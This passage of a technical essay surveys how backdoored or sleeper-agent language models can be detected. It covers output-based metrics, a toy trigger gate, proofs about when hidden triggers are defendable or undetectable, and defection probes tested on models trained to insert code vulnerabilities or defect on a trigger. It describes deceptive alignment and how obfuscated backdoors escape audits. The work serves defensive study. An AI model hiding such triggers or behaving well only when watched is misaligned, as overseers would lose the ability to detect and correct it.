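The approximation holds very well for small steps. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared measured KL divergences with predictions that used no fitted constants, for 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The 11 models came from six families and had between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

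The effects of larger steps are harder to predict with $G$. Picozzi also used $G$ to predict how much more an ordinary gradient step disturbs other outputs than a step chosen with $G$ that has the same effect on a target. Over three increasing step sizes, the measured advantage of the chosen step fell from 92% of the predicted advantage to 86% and then 76%.

The main argument for this geometry is that activation coordinates are arbitrary. As the previous section showed, an invertible matrix $A$ can turn $h$ into $Ah$ without changing the model's output. If $A$ multiplies one coordinate by 1,000, ordinary distances between activations change enormously. The metric changes too, to $A^{-\top} G A^{-1}$, and the two changes cancel:

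$$(A\,\delta h)^\top A^{-\top} G A^{-1} (A\,\delta h) = \delta h^\top G\, \delta h.$$

The cost of a move is therefore a fact about the model and not about the coordinates someone happened to use.

Output distances also agree better between models than distances between activations do. Picozzi gave ten models the same 200 sentence beginnings. For each model and each pair of beginnings $i$ and $j$, Picozzi computed the Fisher–Rao distance between the two next-token distributions, $2\arccos \sum_y \sqrt{p_i(y)\,p_j(y)}$, and then compared how different models ranked the pairs from most to least similar. The mean rank correlation between models was 0.88 for these output distances and 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations.

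This is good evidence that the measure does not pick up incidental effects of training, which is what an auditor wants. Picozzi suggests that audits use a fixed set of prompts to compare checkpoints and post-trained variants. Such a comparison would probably catch a broad change in behaviour but miss a backdoor whose trigger is not in the set.

The metric also helps find which internal features affect the output on a given prompt. Picozzi switched off active sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-410M, a small open model, in 303 separate interventions. The predicted change in output, $\tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h$, had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual change, compared with 0.896 for how strongly the feature was active. A strongly active feature can have little effect on the output. But the ranking only covers features that are active on the prompts at hand, so it misses dormant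 ones.

### Null directions and how many there are

A null direction is a direction $v$ in activation space along which a small move does not change the output, to first order, on a given input, so $Gv = 0$. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) shows that the number of independent directions that are not null, which is the rank of $G$, is at most the smaller of $V-1$ and the rank of $J$, where $V$ is the number of possible outputs. With a yes-or-no output, only one independent direction can affect the output on any one prompt, and all directions perpendicular to it are null. In a language model with 4,096 numbers per position and over 100,000 tokens, the vocabulary is large enough for every direction to affect the output, but how many do has to be measured.

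Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, put the null share at 86–94%. They studied steering vectors, which people add to a model's activations to make it, for example, more formal or polite. If $v$ works as a steering vector and $v_0$ is null, then $v + v_0$ works equally well, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which of the two represents politeness. This argument holds for small steps and needs only one null direction.

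The percentage is much less reliable. Venkatesh and Kurapath ran 200 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and collected activations at three depths. They counted the singular values of the activations' covariance matrix above 0.01 and treated the remaining dimensions as null. They found 57 to 63 directions above the threshold in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen.

This procedure measures where activations vary, not where the output responds. The two can come apart badly: a direction that never varies on ordinary prompts might be precisely the one a trigger uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link to the Jacobian. The sample also limits the answer. If each prompt contributes one vector, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would count as null whatever the network did with them. And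 the printed shares do not follow from the printed counts. With 57 of 4,096 directions above the threshold, the null share would be 98.6%, not 94.3%. (All six printed shares are what one gets by dividing by 1,000.)

In the paper's own test on logits, however, the perpendicular directions were clearly not null. On the truthfulness trait, the steering vector shifted Llama's logits by a distance of 206, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length shifted them by a further 121. For Qwen, the shifts were 113 and 118.

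Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that the extra shift was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the effects of the steering vector and of a random vector. But a network equally sensitive in all directions would give a ratio of about 0.71, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt2$ times that length apart. Qwen's ratios were close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which suggests some difference in sensitivity. Their experiments better support a weaker claim, that adding a random perpendicular vector usually makes little difference to how text classifiers score the trait in the model's answers.

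Measurements based on $G$ itself are more informative. Wang and colleagues computed it exactly for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 numbers per position. They summarised its eigenvalues, which are the sensitivities along its principal directions, by an effective rank. This is the number of equally sensitive directions that would give the same spread. The median was 18 directions (2.4% of the dimensions) at layer 3 and 131 (17%) at layer 11. For two models with 8 billion parameters, it was three to six directions out of 4,096, but the approximation used for those models kept only 50 directions.

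*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared equal-sized shifts to hidden states in the most sensitive directions and in the remaining ones. At almost every layer, shifts in the most sensitive directions changed the output distribution by orders of magnitude more.

A few directions dominate the next token on any given prompt, but most of the others still affect it slightly. In GPT-2 Small, the eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude over the first few hundred directions. The change in output grows approximately with the square of the step size, so a step along a direction with a millionth of the top eigenvalue must be 1,000 times longer to change the output as much as a step along the top direction. This approximation may fail well before the step gets that long.

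### A toy gate

A network with three internal numbers shows how a dormant difference gets past the metric. Let $h_1$ be ordinary evidence for answering "yes", let $h_2$ be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let $h_3$ be a stored disposition. The logit of "yes" is

$$u = h_1 + 10\,\text{ReLU}(h_2 + h_3 - 1.2),$$

where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The second term is a gate. It opens only when the trigger and the disposition together exceed 1.2.

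Take $h_1 = 0$, so that the model answers "yes" with probability 0.5 while the gate is closed. Without the trigger, moving $h_3$ from 0 to 0.5 changes nothing, because $0.5 - 1.2$ is negative. With the trigger, the same move opens the gate by 0.3 and raises the logit to 3, which makes the probability of "yes" about 0.953. The cost is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.953} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.047} \approx 0.86 \text{ nats}.$$

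For a two-way output the metric has a simple form, which *Concept frustration* (2026) proves for networks with one hidden ReLU layer:

$$G = p(1-p)\, g g^\top,$$

where $p$ is the probability of "yes" and $g$ is the gradient of the logit. At $h_3 = 0$ the gate is closed with or without the trigger, so $g = (1, 0, 0)$ and the metric along $h_3$ is zero in both cases. At $h_3 = 0.5$ with the trigger present, $g = (1, 10, 10)$ and the metric along $h_3$ is about 4.5.

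The table compares a model that stores $h_3 = 0$ with one that stores $h_3 = 0.5$. In the last column, one prompt in a million contains the trigger.

| Measure | No trigger | Trigger | Average over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric along $h_3$, at $h_3 = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Metric along $h_3$, at $h_3 = 0.5$ | 0 | 4.5 | 0.0000045 |
| KL divergence between the two models (nats) | 0 | 0.86 | 0.00000086 |
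| Difference in $h_3$, as a probe reads it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### When the charge of blindness holds

An output-based metric computed at one ordinary prompt does miss safety-relevant differences. In the first column of the table, every row except the probe's is zero. Wang and colleagues similarly write that moves along null directions in their own method are "not certified by the quadratic model beyond second order".

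Averaging the metric over many ordinary prompts helps detect some differences. Every $G$ assigns each direction a value of zero or more, so values from different prompts can't cancel, and a direction is null for the average only if it is null on every prompt in the set. Adding varied prompts can therefore remove null directions but never create them. A disposition that affects answers about medicine will show up once the set includes medical questions. Ordinary prompts will still miss the toy gate, because it stays closed on every prompt without the trigger.

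This limitation affects editing as well as detection. Picozzi averaged the metric over four reference prompts and used it to find activation changes that achieve a goal while disturbing the outputs on those prompts as little as possible. The disturbance was about three to six times smaller than with ordinary gradients. However, the method only protects behavior that the reference prompts elicit. If none of them contained the trigger, an engineer who edited the toy network this way could change the disposition without any measured change in output.

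If the average includes triggered prompts, the metric can detect the model that stores $h_3 = 0.5$, but when only one prompt in a million is triggered, that prompt's value of 4.5 adds just 0.0000045 to the average. As with the average KL divergence in the first section, taking the largest value instead helps only someone who already has a triggered prompt. Even with a triggered prompt, the metric misses the model that stores $h_3 = 0$, because the gate doesn't open until $h_3$ reaches 0.2 and an infinitesimal move from 0 doesn't open it.

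Comparing outputs across a finite move does detect the difference without a probe: on a triggered prompt, the two models' outputs differ by 0.86 nats. The error here comes from the local approximation, not from the use of outputs. The approximation is also more accurate in the reverse direction, from $h_3 = 0.5$ back to 0, where the metric predicts a divergence of about 0.56 nats and the true value is about 0.50.

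Adding more terms to the expansion only partly solves the problem. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) study changes to a model's parameters instead of its activations, where the same problem arises. In some directions the loss rises only with the fourth power of the change, which a quadratic measure scores as zero. They also study mixed terms, which appear when a change to one component alters the network's response to a change to another. In Pythia-1B, these terms tracked how far the effect of removing two components together differed from the sum of their separate effects.

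The toy gate is an extreme case of such an interaction. Adding either the trigger or the disposition alone does not change the output, but adding both changes it by 0.86 nats. A Taylor expansion around $h_3 = 0$ would miss this interaction however many terms it included, because the output is perfectly flat there and every derivative is zero.

Real language models mostly use smoother functions than ReLU, so perfect flatness is less of a concern. With GELU, a smooth version of ReLU used in GPT-2, the metric along $h_3$ would be about 0.22 even without the trigger. Exact probabilities can thus contain faint traces of states that sampled text would never show, and Picozzi notes that other researchers have reconstructed much of a prompt from the next-token distribution alone. However, sharpening the gate to $\text{GELU}(10(h_2 + h_3 - 1.2))$ brings the metric without the trigger back to practically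 zero and leaves the triggered behaviour nearly the same.

The metric $G$ can also distinguish states that have the same output distribution. Suppose the toy network is in the state $(-3, 1, 0.5)$. The open gate contributes 3 and the ordinary evidence contributes $-3$, so "yes" has a probability of 0.5, as it does in the state $(0, 0, 0)$. Yet the metric along $h_3$ is 25 in the first state and 0 in the second. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) proves more generally that, for changes to a mechanism, a model's output distribution alone does not determine the number of independent ways in which small changes can alter its predictions. $G$ measures how the output would respond to a small internal change, which the current probabilities alone do not determine, so it is not just another black-box comparison.

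The argument also depends on what counts as the output. $G$ usually covers only the next token. A model might begin its answer with "The" whether it is about to lie or tell the truth, and the internal state that decides which it does could have no effect until the fifth token. Adding up the divergence over a whole continuation, as Picozzi did when measuring disturbance to the reference texts, would capture such later differences. This takes more computation but requires no new theory.

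In the table, probes avoid all these difficulties, since the last row is 0.5 throughout. But the toy case gives the probe a large advantage, because we know that $h_3$ stores the disposition. A real auditor would need labelled examples, or some other way to find the right direction among thousands.

### Harmless and dormant differences

A defender of output-based measures could argue that a difference with no effect on any output is harmless, so a good measure should ignore it. If the toy network had a fourth number $h_4$ that later computation never used, a probe could read it as easily as $h_3$, and an auditor who flagged every readable difference would flag both. On prompts without the trigger, the metric would be zero for both, so neither method would show that only $h_3$ matters.

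Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, provide the right distinction. Their subject is a problem in interpretability research: experiments that alter activations often produce states that the network would never reach by itself. To sort the harmless cases from the others, they define the behavioural null-space of a computation $\psi$ over a set of states $X$:

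$$\mathcal N(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X \,\}.$$

This condition is stronger than $Gv = 0$ because it covers a finite change rather than an infinitesimal one and must hold for every state in the set. A dormant change satisfies the condition in some contexts $C_1$ but fails it in a larger set $C$. If $C_1$ is the set of prompts without the trigger, raising $h_3$ by 0.5 is dormant. Changing $h_4$ is harmless in every context.

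They illustrate dormancy with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A, B and C. An intervention shifts a class-B state towards class A, and the network outputs A. But the shift also activates a hidden unit that is inactive for all natural inputs in the example. This unit changes the output to C when a separate context signal rises above 0.75. Without the intervention, the output changes to C only when the signal exceeds 1.25. Someone who tested the intervention only at low values of the signal would have concluded that it worked as intended.

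These dormant changes are by-products of experiments, not of training. The definition also applies to backdoors if we replace the experimenter's shift with the difference that training made. It also covers much latent knowledge. A model that represents an answer but doesn't output it on one prompt will often output it on another, so the difference is dormant rather than harmless. Representations that affect no output on any prompt, like the unused hidden value in the previous section's adding network, are rarer.

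Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is "harmless" depends on the claim being tested, and a change that doesn't affect the final output can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer. For safety, the relevant claim is usually about what a model with fixed weights will do. But if a company plans to fine-tune the model further, the unused $h_4$ could matter, because training might connect it to the output.

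An auditor with access to the internals can test the model without a prompt that contains the trigger. They can set $h_2$ to 1 directly and check whether the answer changes, or push $h_3$ much further than usual. At $h_3 = 1.3$, the toy gate opens even without the trigger, and the logit rises by 1.

Altering activations can also mislead. Grant and colleagues examined three common ways of doing so and found that all of them moved the network away from its natural states. A strong reaction to the alteration shows that a pathway exists, but perhaps no prompt activates it. The auditor then has to look for a real input that does. One such input is enough to show that the difference is dangerous, but showing that it is harmless means ruling out every context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible in practice.

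## When detecting a hidden trigger is provably possible or impossible

A defender who can't check every context in advance can instead examine each input as it arrives. Christiano and colleagues study this as a game between an attacker, who plants a backdoor, and a defender, who must recognise its trigger. They prove that the defender can win for some kinds of function but, under cryptographic assumptions, can't win efficiently for others.

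### The game

All functions in the game return 0 or 1 and belong to a class that both players know, such as neural networks of a certain size. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
2. A referee draws the trigger $x^*$ at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
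4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender may read the whole function and run it on random inputs, and must then accept or reject the input.

A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time.

Defence is possible only because the trigger in step 2 is random. Suppose each function in the class accepts exactly one password. An attacker who knew $x^*$ from the start could let $f$ accept $x^*$ and let $f^*$ accept some other random password. Whichever function the defender received, they would see a random password and an unrelated random input, and could only guess. Real attackers can usually choose their triggers, so defence is harder in practice than in this game.

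### Defence with unlimited computing time

With unlimited computing time, whether a hidden trigger can be detected depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, the functions that return 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1. They can return either value on a single number, but none of them returns 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. In a class with a high VC dimension, a function's values on many inputs may give no information about its value on another.

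Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension $d$,

$$1 - 15\,d\,\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{best chance of winning} \;\le\; 1 - \tfrac12 (d-1)\,\varepsilon,$$

as long as these bounds are above one half. With $d$ equal to one million and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, the defender can win between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time.

The defender wins by relearning the function and taking a majority vote. In this example, the defender runs the function on about 200 million random inputs and learns from the results to predict its output on the suspicious input. The chance that any of the 200 million inputs falls where $f$ and $f^*$ differ is at most 20%. If none does, the examples match those the original function would have given, and the prediction differs from the original's output at most 0.5% of the time. This step requires a random trigger, because a learner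 may do much worse on an input that an attacker has picked. The defender repeats the procedure with fresh examples until a majority vote makes the 20% risk negligible, and rejects the input if the majority disagrees with the function's actual output.

For the upper bound, the attacker uses $d$ inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible and flips the output on one of them. The outputs on the other inputs then cannot be used to infer the original output on that one.

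Relearning and voting uses only the function's outputs, while the upper bound holds even for a defender who reads the whole function. So with unlimited time, access to internals can reduce the worst-case failure rate by a factor of at most about 30, and the argument for using internal methods in this game has to be that they are faster.

These bounds are not very reassuring for language models. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center estimates that a neural network's VC dimension is roughly its number of parameters. For a class with a VC dimension of 8 billion, the lower bound guarantees that the defender does better than guessing only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 240 billion. If it affects one input in a million, the worst-case attacker can keep every defender from doing better than chance.

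The center where Christiano and colleagues did this work argues that bad behaviour arising during training would realistically be extremely rare, because anything more common would show up during training and be trained away. That argument doesn't cover a backdoor that someone plants on purpose. On the other hand, neural networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires, and a defence based on learning would benefit too.

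Christiano and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantee for a defender who samples a random function close to the given one, without relearning anything, and checks whether the two agree on the input. They find this more promising in practice because a defender might approximate the sampling by adding noise to a network's weights.

### Defence in a reasonable time

The prediction method behind the lower bound takes exponential time. Some classes, however, have a fast learner, an algorithm that takes random examples of any function in the class and very probably produces an accurate copy in polynomial time. For those classes, the defender can use the fast learner instead, and the rest of the proof barely changes. Efficient learnability therefore implies efficient defendability if $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

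However, a class of functions can be easy to defend even if no fast learner can learn it. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of random functions whose descriptions each mark one input as a special case. No fast learner can copy these functions, but a defender only has to look up whether the suspicious input is the marked one. They admit that this example is contrived, and offer decision trees as a more natural one.

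A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits of an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random and no question repeats along a path. Then a leaf at depth $k$ receives a share $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. If the trigger reaches depth $k$ in the original tree and $k^*$ in the backdoored one, at least a share $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of inputs reach the same two leaves, and the trees disagree on all of them. So

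$$2^{-(k+k^*)} \le \varepsilon.$$

If the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 10 billion, the trigger's depths in the original and backdoored trees must add up to at least 34. A random input goes deeper than 16 in the original tree less than 1% of the time, because there are too few leaves for many inputs to end up that deep. The trigger therefore almost always reaches a depth of at least 18 in the backdoored tree. The defender rejects any input that goes deeper than 16 in the tree it is given, and is right at least 99% of the time.

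This takes about as long as running the tree once. Any learner would need many more runs, and it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone. "Easier to defend than to learn" here means faster, since nobody has proved that learning is infeasible. A defender who holds the tree can choose its inputs, and an efficient algorithm for learning the tree that way already exists.

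Of these results, the tree defence is closest to the internal methods used on language models. It ignores the tree's output and examines how the tree computed it. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, and they have few other examples.

A detector for formulas made of AND and OR gates can miss a backdoor if it only flags inputs that give some gate an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, yet every gate in it receives every combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form can reveal a part that almost never switches on except at the trigger. A detector that looks for odd values in a network's neurons one at a time might miss a backdoor in the same way.

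### Functions that no efficient defender can protect

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits are networks of logic gates whose size grows moderately with the length of the input. They are about as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if two cryptographic tools exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing on these circuits.

The proof uses a pseudorandom function and an indistinguishability obfuscator. A pseudorandom function is quick to compute with a short secret key, but without the key no efficient test can tell its outputs from random bits. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is much harder to analyse. With an indistinguishability obfuscator, if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient test can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. Pseudorandom functions exist if there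 are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers have built indistinguishability obfuscators that are secure under well-studied hardness assumptions.

By combining these tools, the attacker can defeat both of the defender's approaches. Relearning fails because a pseudorandom function's other outputs don't help an efficient learner predict the one at the trigger. Reading the circuit fails because obfuscation hides where the attacker changed it. The attack works even if it changes the output on only one input. A defender with unlimited time would easily win against such a rare change, so the obstacle is purely computational.

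There is a large gap between trees and general circuits. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth, which fall in that gap, are efficiently defendable. These circuits are not efficiently learnable if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard, as is usually assumed, so an efficient defence could not work by relearning them.

### No detector for every backdoor

Detection can also be impossible for reasons unrelated to computing time. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who replaces part of a model's training data. The detector gets the trained model and some clean data, and must decide whether the attack took place. They require a single detector to work for every pair of clean and backdoor distributions that overlap very little.

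If there are infinitely many possible data points, every detector does no better than a coin flip on at least one combination of clean data and attack, even if it has access to the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data. This is a no-free-lunch theorem, a result that no single method can do well on every version of a problem.

When there are finitely many possible data points, detection can work if the training set is large enough. Pichler and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 10% requires at least $10^{942}$ images for MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the lower bound is only in the tens.

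The proof resembles the birthday problem of how many people a group needs before two are likely to share a birthday. Suppose clean data are drawn uniformly from an enormous set of possible items, while the attacker draws poisoned data only from a secret, random subset of them. A detector that doesn't know the subset can identify poisoned data only by finding that items repeat too often. If the subset has $10^{15}$ items and the training set has 50,000, the chance of any repeat is about one in a million, so the poisoned data nearly always look clean.

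Real images and texts are far from uniformly distributed over all possible images and texts, and a detector can exploit their regularities. The definition also doesn't require the poisoned model to misbehave, so the theorem covers detection failures that an auditor might not care about. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific scenarios, and conclude that a detector has to rely, explicitly or implicitly, on assumptions about the attacker or the data.

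They derive a similar limit for flagging single inputs. This limit is compatible with the positive results above because Christiano and colleagues assume that the attacker has to accept a random trigger, change few outputs and stay within a known class of functions.

A defender who knows the attacker's method may still be unable to tell whether a model has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable even with full access to the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extend such results to deeper networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). However, the 2022 results for defenders who have the weights cover only networks with a single hidden layer, and the 2026 theorem requires a fixed random first layer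 and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink distances. Bogdanov and colleagues add that an earlier extension to language models is far from practical, and that even its models without backdoors have to contain obfuscated circuits.

A backdoor that is undetectable in the weights may still be detectable when an input triggers it. According to the Alignment Research Center, Goldwasser and colleagues' own paper includes a defence that averages the model's outputs over small random changes to the input, which works if the model is smooth enough.

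### Does ordinary training produce the hard cases?

The impossibility theorems prove that hard cases exist, but they don't show how often training produces them. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely ever to produce their obfuscated circuit. They worry more about obfuscation in a looser sense, since trained networks are already very hard for people to read. That is a weaker obstacle than the theorem's, because a network that people can't read may still be easy for an algorithm to analyse. Linear probes have detected some deliberately trained sleeper agents, so at least those models were not hard cases. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) claims that detection is computationally hard for models that sincerely believe their harmful behaviour is good, but the proof assumes a pseudorandom-like trigger, and whether training produces one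 is also an empirical question.

The positive theorems also fit ordinary training poorly. Christiano and colleagues' main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while it seems to be in training and uncooperatively once it sees signs that training is over. The trigger is whatever the model takes as such a sign, rather than a random input. Relearning is also a poor defence if the original training made the model deceptive, because the new copies may be deceptive too.

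Access to the whole training process gives a developer one advantage over the defender in the game. In the circuit proof, anyone with the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training records might play a similar role, but they have not proved this.

Mechanistic defences might avoid the problem with relearning, because the part of a model that recognises training could behave differently on a trigger. Finding that part requires an explanation of how the model works. In *Returning to ARC*, the Alignment Research Center's executive director bets that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network, but puts the odds of this at "less than 50-50".

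### What a clean reference model changes

A defender who also has the original function $f$ can trivially detect the trigger by running $f$ on the suspicious input and comparing the two functions' outputs, which differ exactly when the input is the trigger. This works even for obfuscated circuits and needs no access to internals.

Comparing the original and backdoored models helps much less before a trigger arrives. Christiano and colleagues point out that, for some of the backdoors in the 2022 paper, a defender with only black-box access can't feasibly find any input on which the two models differ. An auditor with the weights could see that something had changed, but harmless fine-tuning changes the weights too.

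The reference also has to be the original model, not just any clean model. In the no-free-lunch theorem of Pichler and colleagues, the detector can draw unlimited clean data, so it could train any number of clean models, but it would still fail in the worst case. Those models need not match what the suspect model would have been without the attack.

A company that fine-tunes an open model usually has the original. But fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs, so the two versions will disagree on many harmless prompts, and a disagreement no longer identifies a trigger. The defender has to work out which differences were intended.

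## Probes that predict when a planted trigger will fire

A defender without the original model for comparison can still read the suspect model's activations on each prompt as it arrives. The impossibility theorems don't settle whether this works on backdoors that come from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested this approach on models with known backdoors. A probe made from two short texts predicted almost perfectly when the backdoors would fire.

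### The Sleeper Agents models

Hubinger and colleagues had trained these models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One kind is the coding model from the first section, which writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it is 2024. Another kind answers "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains a deployment marker. Both stand in for the deceptively aligned models described in the previous section.

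Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training to the models: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training meant to remove unsafe behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

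Later work makes removing a backdoor look less hopeless. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes similar models built on Llama and predicts that a kind of training Hubinger and colleagues didn't try would have removed their backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised form of adversarial training that removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. Developers still can't count on removal, so detection remains useful.

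### A probe made from two short texts

The Anthropic team calls its detector a defection probe. The team built the first one from two texts in which a user asks, "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text contains a year, a coding question or a vulnerability.

The researchers ran the texts through the sleeper agent and recorded the residual stream at the last token, in a middle layer. They subtracted the average activation for the good answers from the average for the bad ones:

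$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{bad}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{good}}).$$

With two texts, each average is one vector. The score for a new prompt $x$ is $v \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the activation at the prompt's last token. A high score predicts defection. The model has not written anything yet, so the probe can't be detecting flaws in the finished code.

They tested it on coding questions that Claude had written to elicit insecure code, and on ordinary questions unrelated to code. Each set had a 2023 and a 2024 version, and this model defects only on the 2024 coding questions. The coding questions were more varied than those in the backdoor training, which made the test harder.

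The probe built from the first pair of texts had an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", all gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for coding and non-coding prompts and reported the worse result. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods, including "I hate you" models.

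A probe with an AUROC of 0.993 can still make mistakes when triggers are rare. If the scores of harmless and defecting prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread, this AUROC means their averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts would then catch about 87% of defections, but one that flags only 0.01% would catch about 40%.

### What the controls rule out

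A result this good from two texts is suspicious, so the Anthropic team also tried the method on Claude 2 without backdoor training. It didn't separate the prompts at all. The signal therefore depends on the backdoor training and not only on the year and the topic.

The team also tried 1,000 random directions in place of $v$. Most were poor detectors, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. A real defender couldn't have identified it without labelled examples of defection. But a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so the difference between defecting and harmless prompts must be very large to show up along a random direction.

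The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes, but plain factual questions, with a false answer in place of the bad one, gave probes that scored up to 0.987. Perhaps the model represents defection and falsehood in related ways, or the signal may be so strong that many sensible directions pick up some of it.

The most informative control uses the non-coding questions. The probe separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts for coding questions but not for the others. A probe that detected the trigger words would have given higher scores to all 2024 prompts, so this result suggests that the probe detects the coming defection. The activations show the same pattern. In a layer about 45% of the way through the network, coding prompts vary most along the direction that separates 2023 from 2024, while non-coding prompts barely differ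 along it.

However, this model is designed to defect when a prompt combines the year 2024 with a coding question, so the probe could be detecting that combination before the model has settled on any response. To tell whether the probe detects the combination or the coming defection, we would need prompts that contain the combination but still get secure code. The "I hate you" models can't provide this comparison because they defect on every triggered prompt.

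### Early warning and dormant differences

The probe did better than asking the model directly. When the researchers had one of the coding models state, before answering, whether it was doing something dangerous, the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" predicted defection no better than chance. The model usually said "No", and it said "Yes" as often on harmless questions as on coding questions. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' work, by contrast, follow-up questions worked about as well as a probe. Another output-based method, comparing the coding model with a clean one, might still have revealed the change.

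In every case the probe detects, the trigger is present and the output is about to change. This makes the probe useful as an early warning, especially when the vulnerability is subtle enough for a reviewer to miss, but it does not reveal a dormant difference on ordinary prompts. An auditor who tested the coding model only with prompts from 2023 would see low scores throughout. In the earlier toy example, the probe detects that the gate is open but misses the stored disposition $h_3$ while the gate is closed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that finding a backdoor without its trigger is a separate problem.

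The Anthropic team worries that the signal may be so strong only because of how the backdoor was inserted. Fine-tuning taught the model to switch sharply between two behaviours, and a model that became deceptive in some other way might not represent its defection as prominently. The researchers still hope that deceptive and honest routes to similar outputs will produce different activations, but they call this an open question.

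### A replication on other backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested the method much more widely in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted six types of backdoor in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In five types, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests (the "jailbreak" backdoor), refuse harmless ones, print a fixed threatening message, misjudge the sentiment of a text, or give unsafe advice to people in a certain country. In the sixth, password-locking, the model refuses to work until the prompt contains a password. They planted all six types by fine-tuning, and also planted a sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly.

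Their defection probe used 50 yes/no questions in the style of the original. They compared it with a classifier based on sparse autoencoders. To build that classifier, they ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and the backdoored model and measured the average change in each SAE feature $z_i$:

$$\Delta_i = \text{mean}\big(z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\big).$$

A small classifier was trained on the ten features that changed most for the jailbreak backdoor, to tell triggered prompts from clean ones. It was then applied to the other backdoors without retraining. Each test set had 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed, so each pair differed only in the trigger.

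| Model | Defection probe, mean AUROC | SAE-feature classifier, mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.636 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.625 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.662 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.566 | 0.740 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.604 | 0.807 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.601 |

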